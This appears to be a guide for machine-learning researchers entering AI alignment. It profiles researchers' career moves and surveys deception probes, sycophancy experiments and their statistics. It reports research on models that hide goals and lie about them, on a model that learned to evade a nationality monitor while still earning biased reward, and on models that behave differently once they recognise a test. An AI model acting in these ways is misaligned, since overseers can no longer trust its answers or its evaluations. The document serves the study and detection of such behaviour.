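AI companies increasingly train agents, which pursue goals and may therefore have reasons to deceive people or resist shutdown. A Scientist AI would have no goals in the world and would only try to explain and predict. One part would generate theories to explain its observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. When several theories fitted the data but gave different answers, the probabilities would reflect that uncertainty. The hope is that such a system would have no reason to slant its answers, because it would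 have no goal that a false answer could serve.

Human scientists could use the Scientist AI for research. It could also act as a guardrail around somebody else's agent. For example, before the agent deleted a database, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this would cause serious harm, and the surrounding software would block the deletion if the estimate were too high.

One difficulty is that someone could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out its answers. Another is that the probabilities are only as good as the training that produced them. No computer can weigh every possible theory, so LawZero has to approximate, and the approximation might fail in the unfamiliar situations where people most need a warning.

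Bengio reports that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to the work in October 2026. The funding suggests that both governments take the plan seriously, but it doesn't show that the design works. He writes that he has never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control.

He was able to stay in academia after founding LawZero. At the end of 2025, the NeurIPS tutorial still listed him under the Université de Montréal and Mila, the AI institute there. He also continued to work in machine learning, though on a very different kind of system. His letter suggests that he is less comfortable with his own career than he was, because he now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier.

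### Scott Aaronson

Aaronson, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had spent most of his career on what quantum computers can and cannot do. Since about 2005 he had known people who worried about AI risk. He doubted that superintelligent AI would arrive soon, and even if the danger was real, he could not see what anyone could usefully do about it.

He explained the objection when Filan (2023) interviewed him. To make progress, he said, a science needs a clear mathematical theory or experimental data, because researchers need an external way to find out when they are wrong. Quantum computing had theory long before it had interesting experiments, and deep learning had a lot of data but almost no theory. Alignment had neither for decades, so he didn't think scientists could get far with it, however important it was.

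Readers of Scott Aaronson's blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. In *OpenAI!*, the June 2022 post announcing his move, he quotes his reply that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that someone could potentially answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He added that he had a terrible record of working on topics merely because he felt he should. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and asked if he was serious. Aaronson wondered at first why the company would want a quantum computing theorist, but he accepted.

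OpenAI had not given Scott Aaronson a specific question, and when he announced his move he still didn't know what he would work on. He listed three possible topics: how a system can learn when a single wrong move could be fatal, what counts as an explanation of a network's output, and how a weaker agent can check a stronger one. He had come to believe that he could find a good question, because researchers could now test their ideas on GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, and because Paul Christiano, whom he had taught as an undergraduate, had laid the foundations of a mathematical theory. When a researcher says they would need a specific question, an employer may therefore be able to offer time to look for one.

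Some critics accused him of waiting until the subject was respectable, and he largely admitted it. He could think of almost no research programmes that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science, so he thought it made sense to join one when he could see how it would become mainstream. He acknowledged that this reasoning might be self-serving.

His best-known result came soon after he arrived and was not on his list. It was a way to watermark a language model's text so that someone with a secret key can later recognise it. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability *p* and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme instead uses the secret key and the preceding tokens to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate, then picks the candidate with the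 largest *r*^(1/*p*).

Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and the key produces *r* values of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog". Then "cat" scores 0.5^(1/0.9), about 0.46, and "dog" scores 0.9^10, about 0.35, so the model writes "cat". "Dog" would have needed an *r* above roughly 0.93 to win. If the *r* values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each candidate wins with the probability the model gave it, so the writing is no worse than before. But the winning tokens tend to have high *r* values. Anyone with the key can recompute these values for a document and check whether they are too high to be chance. With enough text, they can be more than 99.9% certain of the answer.

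The scheme can't mark text where the model has only one good way to continue, since there is no random choice to replace. A student could also remove the mark by asking for an essay in French and putting it through a translation program. OpenAI never deployed the scheme, partly because it feared that customers would leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind deployed something very similar but restricts access to the tool that detects the mark.

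Watermarking helps people catch misuse, so it is more AI safety research than alignment research. Aaronson reports that some alignment colleagues told him they cared about stopping a superintelligence, not about undergraduates' term papers. He answers that the work raises the deeper question of whether developers can mark an AI so that people can always recognise its output.

He has since worked on a problem closer to alignment, a conjecture by Christiano about interpretability. It concerns a network that takes a string of 2*n* zeros and ones and returns *n* numbers, where a result counts as a catastrophe if every number is negative. If the signs behaved like coin flips, each input would have a 1 in 2^*n* chance of catastrophe, so about 2^*n* of the 2^(2*n*) possible inputs should be catastrophic. A network with none would be an enormous coincidence. Christiano conjectures that such a network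 always has some structure that explains its good behaviour, and that a short, easily checked proof could identify that structure with high confidence.

If he is right, that is encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand why a network behaves safely. Aaronson doubts it, and suspects that the reason may often be impossible to find. He and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, have not settled the question, but they worked out which random networks it makes sense for. For networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep, it makes sense only if the activation function, the simple rule that each artificial neuron applies to its input, has an average output of zero over normally distributed inputs.

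In *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on his October 2025 talk, Aaronson says that recent progress in alignment has come almost entirely from experiments, and that he still has no systematic answer to what theorists can contribute. He has separate problems where theory helped or plausibly could. OpenAI's alignment team had been most excited about using famous theorems to show how a weak but honest checker could force a powerful, untrustworthy AI to tell the truth. But those theorems require a precise mathematical statement to check, and nobody has formulated "this AI will do what I want" as one.

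Yet as his leave ended in 2024, he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that his 15 years of mostly avoiding the subject seemed "like a huge mistake". By then, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had recruited him, had resigned, and OpenAI was dividing their team among other teams.

He had given up little to make the move. OpenAI first took him on for a year, which became two, and he worked mostly from Texas as a temporary contractor without equity. He also kept 30% of his time for his quantum centre and his students. In 2025 he announced in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that he would build a group on theory and alignment at Austin while continuing with quantum computing. Good Ventures lists the grant as $1.65 million over three years. In his 2025 talk he described himself as "moonlighting" in alignment, so he may never have switched in the strict sense.

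### Someone who went back

An author who writes as rmoehn had a much harder time. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes their four years of trying to enter the field from Kagoshima in southern Japan. They had a bachelor's degree in computer science and spent the first year as a research student at Kagoshima University, experimenting with reinforcement learning systems that people can interrupt. Christiano later funded them for nine months. Two grant programmes then turned them down, and they went back to looking for software work.

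They blamed only themselves. They knew too little mathematics and machine learning, lived far from other alignment researchers and kept jumping between projects, so they started each one from scratch. They thought it might have been better to build on programming language theory, which already interested them, than to take up machine learning because it seemed most relevant.

Aaronson had said something similar about himself. He knew he worked badly on topics he felt he should work on, and rmoehn concluded that they had spent four years doing that. Rmoehn also lacked the outside check that Aaronson considers essential. They could tell whether the software they wrote worked, but they always doubted whether their research was useful. Even so, they did not turn against the field, and in their full title they tell other people to stay.

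Their experience is a poor guide to what a professor should expect, because they had no established research career to bring with them and they left in 2020, when the field was smaller. It does show what the move can be like for someone with no academic post to return to.

### Trigger, method and security

| | What prompted the move | What they could reuse | What they could fall back on |
|---|---|---|---|
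| Bowman | Fast progress on benchmarks, contact with effective altruists | Dataset building, work with human participants | A post at NYU |
| Bengio | ChatGPT | Deep learning | A post in Montreal |
| Aaronson | GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, an invitation from OpenAI | Complexity theory | A post at Austin |
| rmoehn | A sense that they should | Programming | Software work |

All three professors say that new models changed their minds, but they drew different lessons. Bengio concluded that the danger was closer than he had thought, and Bowman's main conclusion was that progress was faster than anyone had planned for. Aaronson was most impressed that the subject had become testable. Thousands of other researchers saw the same models and did not switch, but Bowman and Aaronson each also had a personal contact and an organisation ready to host them. Bengio had colleagues who had been warning him for years,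 and he founded his own organisation.

Bowman and Aaronson could both use their old methods almost immediately. Bowman's paper on sandwiching appeared in the year he set up his group, and Aaronson had his watermark before ChatGPT came out. Gates's interested researchers likewise said they wanted a project close to their existing work. But familiar methods don't guarantee a good fit with alignment. Although Aaronson's gave him a quick result, after three years he was still looking for where they mattered most.

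The professors also had less to lose if they failed. Potts describes Bowman as tenured, and both Bowman and Aaronson moved while on leave, so after a wasted year they would have lost some papers and some pride. A rejected grant application ended rmoehn's attempt. The risk for a PhD student or an untenured lecturer is somewhere in between, so a professor's ease may not be good evidence that the move is safe for them.

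People who publish such accounts tend to be senior and mostly content with the move, and they are often recruiting. Bowman's post encourages NLP researchers to follow him and mentions forthcoming vacancies, Aaronson's talk opens with an appeal for students and postdocs, and Bengio tells his readers that LawZero needs people like them. Aaronson is the most useful source of the three because he wrote before, during and after his time at OpenAI, so readers can compare his hopes with his results. A junior academic who made the same move and lost a chance at tenure would have much less reason to write about it, especially while looking for another job.

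## Which ML subfields lead into alignment and what each brings

Bowman and Aaronson both reused old methods in alignment. How much other researchers can do the same depends partly on their subfield. Researchers from almost every subfield also bring a habit that was harmless there but misleads them in alignment.

Some ML subfields are already close to alignment. When CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looked for AI safety in the scientific literature, it searched for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which ML researchers also pursue for other reasons. The routes into alignment from data collection, learning theory or fairness are less obvious. Methods are also easier to bring into alignment than researchers are, and some of the papers that show a method transferring are by researchers who already worked on safety.

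### Interpretability: probes from grammar to deception

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the approach to 2015, when NLP researchers used it to find out what word vectors captured about grammar and meaning.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model represents parts of speech. They take sentences in which linguists have labeled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, run them through the model, and record the activations for each word at one layer. Without changing the model, they train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations, then test it on new sentences. If the probe predicts the labels well, the activations contain information about parts of speech.

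By 2019 a probe could recover the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. In "the dog that chased the cat barked", the words "cat" and "barked" are adjacent but three grammatical steps apart (from "cat" to "chased" to "dog" to "barked"). The structural probe, which *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) reviews and extends, is a linear transformation of the word vectors, trained to make the distance between any two match the number of steps between the words. An algorithm can then rebuild the sentence's grammatical tree from these distances.

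A good score can reflect the probe more than the model, though. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe could get right only by memorising. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% on the real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random ones, while a simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2% respectively. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity. The gap was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network, so by that measure the linear probe gives much better evidence about the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, includes the same check.

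To detect deception with a probe, researchers mainly have to change the labels it is trained on. They get a model to give both honest and deceptive answers, usually by telling it which to give. Then they record its activations, train the probe to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and choose a threshold, the score at which the probe flags an answer as deceptive. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Caught in the Act* that their best probes were more than 90% accurate, but those on their smallest models did no better than chance.

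If researchers tell a model to lie, a probe meant to detect lying can succeed just by recognising the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports one check in which probes could tell the instructions apart even when the answers made no claim that could be true or false.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. The team then put both kinds of answer after the same character instruction, so the probes could no longer use the instruction to separate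 them. One probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it usually ranked the false answer as more truthful.

Another test checked whether the probes confused truth with obedience. The instructions were to give the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance, and the exception failed other tests. The probes had apparently learned partly to detect disobedience. Lennart Bürger, a co-author, had helped develop one of the failed probes. The team improved on it mainly by adding training examples with instructions to give the wrong answer, and the new probe scored about 0.98 on both versions of the character test. The team expects that other misleading cues remain.

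In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) moved from studying lies that researchers request to studying lies that models learn through training. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they trained 13 models to hide something and deny it, and used each model's written reasoning to confirm that its denials were lies rather than mistakes. Detectors that did not read this reasoning had reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on requested lies. On the trained models, their balanced accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code behind a well-known earlier probe. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate, but the corrected figure was 73.2%.

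Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got far better results on the same kind of problem. They trained more powerful probes on about 163,000 conversations from 28 sources and settings. In one experiment, two models denied having a hidden goal in identical words, but only one of them had such a goal. The best probe ranked the lie as more deceptive 99.5% of the time. Since the text was identical, the probe must have picked up a difference inside the models. Narrow training data and weak probes therefore seem to explain much of the earlier failure. The new probes also did well at monitoring software agents for sabotage.

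### What a high probe score establishes

A high score on new examples, with good controls, shows that a model's activations contain information that separates honest from deceptive answers in that test. This may be all an engineer needs for a useful monitor, which only has to classify new cases correctly. So Hollinsworth and colleagues could reasonably use the kind of powerful probe that Hewitt and Liang distrusted because they wanted to know what the model itself represents.

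A high probe score does not establish that the model uses the information. Belinkov stresses that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe can find information that does not affect what the model does. This problem persists in research on grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that probes for sentence structure fail to explain how well models do on grammar tests, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such probes may rely on shallow cues.

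Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that the model believes to be false. They do not try to catch true statements that mislead. Finding a statement the model believes to be false also doesn't establish intent, because the statement may not be part of a plan.

A probe with a high score can still raise mostly false alarms. At one threshold, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught 94% of the lying denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. If 100 out of 100,000 answers were lies, a probe with the same rates would catch 94 of them and wrongly flag 2,997 honest answers, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

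Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among several in an audit, and the strong hope is that they will justify claims such as "we are at least 95% sure that this model does not believe it has a certain goal." The later results make the weak hope much more credible. They support the strong hope less, because researchers gave the models their hidden goals, and a capable model that acquired a goal by accident might represent its lies differently.

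### NLP evaluation and data collection

Probes depend on labels, so alignment needs people who know how labels can be wrong. NLP researchers have experience defining what a test measures, collecting examples, checking whether annotators agree and designing controls. Bowman applied this experience to scalable oversight in his sandwiching experiments, and it is just as useful for measuring deception.

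*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the examples of strategic deception they need to test a detector. A model playing a deceptive character may only be following instructions. If developers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may be reacting to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. Some prompts also seem to change what a model believes, in which case its false answer is sincere.

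In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) applied an evaluator's checks to research of this kind. One deception benchmark had a claimed 97.1% agreement with human judges, but they found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive. When they rescored the same model outputs with different judge models and cut-off rules, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

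Their control experiment is even more useful. Other researchers had found that training a model on narrowly harmful examples can make it misbehave more widely. Gupta and colleagues trained a model on harmless but unusual statements of aesthetic taste, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. Without such a control, researchers could mistake the effects of unusual training data for those of harmful data.

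NLP researchers are used to treating the correct label as independent of the model, and this habit misleads them in alignment work. A word's part of speech is the same whichever model reads the sentence, but the same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another. Dataset builders therefore have to find out what each model believes before they can label its answers as honest or dishonest. They also have to consider that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which was not a concern for grammar datasets.

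### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers know how to train systems on rewards and how that training can go wrong. Alignment needs both kinds of knowledge because people cannwrite down everything they want from a general system. In reward learning, as CSET describes it, a system learns what its objective should be as well as how to meet it. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

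In alignment, the reward only stands in for what people want, unlike the score in a computer game, which defines success even when an agent finds a strange way to earn it. Smith and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning trained a model to assess loan applications. One copy of the model summarised each application, and another decided from the summary. The researchers had deliberately biased the data so that favouring certain nationalities earned reward, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities more critically, which avoided the penalty and still earned the reward.

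Something similar could happen if developers rely on a lie detector during training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a detector separated requested lies from truthful answers almost perfectly (0.90 to 1.00 on a measure like AUROC), but scored only 0.53 to 0.72 on lies the models told without being asked. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive test answers were spontaneous, so a good overall score could hide this weakness. Training that penalises only the lies a detector catches could teach a model to tell the lies it misses.

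An RL researcher is well prepared to look for gaps between the reward and the intended behavior, but has to stop treating a rising reward as evidence that training is going well, because it may be the first sign that the model has found such a gap.

### Adversarial robustness

Robustness researchers measure how a system performs in the worst case instead of on average. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists worst-case testing as one reason to study robustness, along with security and comparing machine abilities with human ones. Alignment researchers also need to measure worst-case behavior, because a model that behaves well in nearly every conversation could still do great harm in one.

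The classic work on image classifiers limits how much an adversary may change a picture, for example by at most 8 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. A picture changed so little still shows the same thing, so its correct label stays the same, which wouldn't be true if the adversary could turn a cat into a dog.

People who misuse a language model aren't limited to making small changes to known requests. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the request looked like. A defence that holds for slightly altered versions of known requests may therefore not hold for the requests people will actually make.

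Success is also harder to measure. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and some of these judges count anything except a refusal as harmful. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that the judge misses. A model that refuses everything also looks safe, so researchers have to measure usefulness too.

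This criticism comes from inside the subfield. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote the paper, had worked on evaluating defences for older ML systems, and they and their colleagues note that even the problem of tiny image changes remains largely unsolved. Robustness researchers probably won't arrive with a working defence for language models, but they bring long experience of defences that looked strong because nobody had tested them rigorously. They need to give up the tiny, fixed perturbation, which made results easy to compare but never reflected what a determined person would do.

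### Uncertainty and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers in this area test systems on data chosen to differ from the training data, and study when a system should pass an uncertain decision to something more reliable. Both methods help with supervising a model in situations its developers did not test, which is an alignment problem.

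*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) applied them to probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is misuse prevention rather than alignment, but a deception probe would face the same difficulties. Neel Nanda, a co-author, already worked on safety, so the paper is more an example of a method moving into the field than of a person doing so.

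The team trained probes on short inputs because training on long ones takes far more compute, and found that existing designs performed poorly on long inputs. One difficulty is that averaging a probe's scores over all the tokens dilutes high scores when the input is long. If 20 tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.2 over 100 tokens but 0.002 over 10,000. A probe that takes the highest score gives 1 in both cases, and the team's new designs use maximums in a similar way.

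They also gave the probe two thresholds. The system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the higher one. It passes the rest to a language model, which is slower and more expensive but handles unfamiliar inputs better. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

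In alignment, distribution shift can be a response to the safeguard, whereas researchers who study shift often think of it as accidental, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Kramár and colleagues' methods did little to reduce the success of adversaries who adapted to the defence, and a deceptive model might also behave differently once it recognised a test. The probe's uncertainty offers little protection in such cases, because the probe passes on only the requests it scores as uncertain and may give confident but wrong scores to the others.

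### Learning theory

Learning theorists prove when a system trained on limited or faulty data will do well on new data. Their most direct route into alignment is to work out when weak-to-strong generalization succeeds, meaning that a strong model trained by a weaker supervisor does not just copy the supervisor's mistakes. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove results about how this can happen as networks learn features of the data. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses simpler networks, in which the hidden features are random and only the final layer learns.

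Whether a stronger model can do better than the weak model that teaches it depends on the kind of mistakes the weak model makes. Suppose a weak model labels photographs of cats and dogs and gets 20% wrong at random. A stronger model trained on those labels finds no pattern in the errors, so it may learn the real distinction and do better than its teacher. If the weak model instead labels every Siamese cat a dog, the errors form a pattern, and the stronger model may learn it.

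Theorists can state exactly which assumptions lead to the hoped-for outcome, but they risk choosing assumptions because they allow a proof. Human supervisors probably make many systematic mistakes, and a capable model might learn to predict and exploit them. A theorem about random features doesn't cover that possibility. Ngo's complaint that the original OpenAI project kept to older ML concepts also applies to the proofs. A theorist who wants to help with alignment has to ask whether the assumptions could hold for a model that knows it has a supervisor.

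### Fairness and human-computer interaction

Fairness researchers would recognise the loan experiment. Banning mentions of nationality does not prevent discrimination if other words can stand in for it. An auditor can instead submit pairs of applications that differ only in nationality and compare the results. The same method could expose some hidden behaviour in language models without first determining what the model intends.

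For example, some of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained assumed that the user was a woman but denied it when asked. When one of these models translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms for the speaker. An auditor could notice this by comparing the model's translations with those of the original model, even if the model denied making the assumption.

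Fairness audits usually start with a list of traits to vary, such as sex or nationality. An audit for a hidden goal may have no such list, so the researcher has to search for the trigger as well as measure its effect.

Human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers study how people express what they want and how they notice when a system has misunderstood them. The 2026 experiments with people who described software in plain language apply this to scalable oversight. In alignment, HCI researchers need to stop treating a satisfied user as proof of a good system. Smith and colleagues mention the concern that chatbots' flattery may strengthen delusions in vulnerable users, who might well rate such a chatbot highly.

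For a junior researcher, it can also be more practical to start in an established subfield. In *Aligning Models w/o Alignment* (2021), Ayrton San Joaquin, then an undergraduate in Asia with no connections to the leading labs, planned to work on robustness and fairness because those fields already had funding and support. That argument is weaker now that alignment has its own conference tracks and fellowships, but it still partly applies to people far from the labs.

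### Methods and habits by subfield

| Subfield | Method carried over | Alignment problem served | Main thing to unlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and probing | Classifiers trained on activations, with controls | Detecting deception | Reading a high score as proof of what the model uses or intends |
| NLP evaluation and data collection | Careful labels, human baselines, control datasets | Measuring misbehaviour and testing oversight | Assuming that the right label is the same for every model |
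| Reinforcement learning | Training on learned rewards | Conveying goals that people cannot write down | Treating reward as the goal itself |
| Adversarial robustness | Worst-case testing of defences | Preventing rare but serious failures | Assuming a tiny, fixed perturbation |
| Uncertainty and distribution shift | Deliberately different test data, handing over unsure cases | Supervising models in untested situations | Treating shifts as accidents |
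| Learning theory | Proofs with explicit assumptions | Learning from weaker supervisors | Choosing assumptions because they allow a proof |
| Fairness | Audits with matched pairs | Finding behaviour that a model conceals | Expecting to know in advance which trait matters |
| HCI | Studies of people using systems | Helping non-experts specify and check work | Treating user satisfaction as success |

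## Which experimental skills carry over

ML researchers in every subfield know how to collect data, train models and measure results, and most of the work in an alignment experiment is the same. Following one experiment from start to finish is the easiest way to find the unfamiliar parts.

This experiment is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. If someone asks a neutral question, the model gives the right answer. If the user adds that they think the answer is something else, the model switches to that. A researcher wants to know whether a change in training makes this less common. (Choosing a question worth asking is a separate skill.)

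| Step | What the researcher does | Does an ML researcher already have the skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt set | Writes questions and adds a user's wrong opinion | Mostly, except for deciding when agreement is wrong |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model to ignore the opinion | Yes |
| Sampling | Collects answers from the old and new versions | Yes |
| Grading | Has another model judge the answers | Partly |
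| Statistics | Works out whether the difference could be luck | Partly |
| Ablations | Removes or changes parts of the method | Yes, but some of the controls are new |

### From prompts to grades

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind at Google DeepMind. The team took multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and made two versions of each. The clean version was just the question, and in the wrapped version the user also said they liked a particular wrong answer. They trained on questions from three benchmarks and tested on a fourth, MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects.

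A user's opinion about an exam question is plainly right or wrong. Ordinary conversation is harder, because a model should agree with valid claims and respect genuine preferences. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 3,298 prompts and labelled the user's claim in each, for example as invalid, contested or impossible to verify. Without such labels, an experiment could reward a model for contradicting users who are right. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) also describes dropping training questions the model can't answer, because a model that repeats a user's guess for lack of a better answer isn't really giving in.

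Fine-tuning is the most familiar step. Irpan and colleagues had the model answer each clean question, then trained it to give the same answer to the wrapped version. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised the rate of avoiding sycophancy from 86.0% to 89.2%, while accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions fell from 90.3% to 89.1%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, made the model more sycophantic, lowering the avoidance rate to 73.0%. Training on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model, cut MMLU accuracy to 66.4%.

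Even a seemingly simple step like sampling can produce a false success. In one run in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a small open model had a low sycophancy score very early in training, but the software could extract a usable answer to only 37 of the 100 validation questions. The researchers had set a minimum of 90%, so they did not count the score. Many ML engineers would have been suspicious of such a fast improvement even without that rule.

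Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, just to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the behaviour under study. If a model gives in on 30% of attempts at a question, always taking its likeliest answer could show no sycophancy there at all. Miller recommends sampling each question several times instead. In his example, with yes-or-no scores and questions of evenly spread difficulty, two samples per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions also adds variance.

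Simple code can score multiple-choice answers, but free conversation needs a human or a model to grade it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader sorted each response into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation, then combined that type with the label on the user's claim. The grader agreed with the majority of human labellers on 275 of 299 responses, and with experts on 92.9% of another 99 responses.

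A sample of easy cases can make a grader look better than it is. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues therefore hand-labelled responses on which the grader had scored two similar models differently, since these were likely to be borderline. Their labels matched the grader's 91% of the time on whether a response was unsafe, but only 79% of the time on whether the model had refused a harmless request.

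### How many answers are enough

Suppose the original model is sycophantic in 12% of its answers, and the researcher hopes the new training brings this down to 8%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of independent answers needed from each version is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.04² ≈ 880.

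The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With only 200 answers from each version, the experiment would miss the fall almost three times out of four. Smaller effects take many more answers to detect. Irpan and colleagues' improvement on Gemini, which cut failures from 14.0% to 10.8%, would take about 1,660 from each version.

Answers to five paraphrases of one question are not independent, so a researcher who rewords questions to reach 880 will need more answers. If the correlation between the paraphrases' answers is 0.5, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, called the design effect. The researcher then needs about 2,640 answers from each version, which takes 528 questions in five wordings each instead of 880 separate questions.

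The 0.5 is an assumption, but Miller gives real figures to compare it with. MGSM, a school maths benchmark, has 250 questions, each in ten languages. Allowing for this repetition made the standard error 1.88 times larger, which implies a correlation of a little under 0.3 between versions of a question. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

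On the other hand, the two versions of the model answer the same questions, which helps. Both will find some questions harder than others, so Miller recommends comparing their scores question by question. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls by about half, and the original 880 becomes about 450. (Miller's worked example says a third, but his formula gives a half.)

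Grading errors further increase the number of answers needed. Suppose a grader misses 10% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which makes it about 94% accurate here. True rates of 12% and 8% would be measured as 15.2% and 11.8%, and detecting this smaller gap would take about 1,580 answers from each version instead of 880.

None of this is advanced statistics, but Miller notes that published comparisons of language models often put the highest score in bold without testing whether the difference could be noise. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, argues that the methods existed but researchers lacked a standard tool for using them. An ML researcher may therefore have learned the formulas as a student and never needed them at work.

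### Ruling out other explanations

ML researchers use ablations to find which parts of a method matter. Irpan and colleagues tried a version of their training that matched the model's internal activations, rather than its words, on the clean and wrapped questions. On a small model, Gemma 2 2B, updating all the layers raised avoidance of sycophancy to 64.0%, and updating only the last half raised it to 60.0%. This suggests the behaviour does not depend on the later layers alone.

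*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* includes a similar check on a method that tunes only selected attention heads, small components that combine information from different parts of a text. The model was sycophantic in 43% of cases with the selected heads switched off, compared with 59% with 32 random heads switched off. The selected heads therefore seem to be specifically connected with sycophancy.

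The less familiar controls test whether the model has learned the intended behaviour or only a shortcut. A model that always contradicts the user would get a perfect score on a test for sycophancy, so the researcher also needs prompts in which the user is right. It is also important to vary the form of the prompt. In the same attention-head experiment, tuning cut sycophancy from 24% to 3% with the default prompt, but only from 26.6% to 19% with another, and the smaller drop could have been due to chance.

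### What ordinary benchmarks do not teach

Most ML benchmarks report averages, which can hide the rare failures that matter in alignment. Zero failures in 300 independent trials would rule out only failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That model would fail about 10,000 times in a million conversations. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

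A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Few real users paste in an exam question and mention which answer they like, so a capable model could well notice. Suppose a model gives in to 12% of real users, but recognises 60% of test prompts and never gives in on those. The measured rate is then 4.8%. If training only raises the share of test prompts it recognises to 75%, the measured rate falls to 3%, but the model still gives in to 12% of real users. Benchmark researchers already worry that models have memorised test questions, but a model could recognise a test even if it had never seen the questions.

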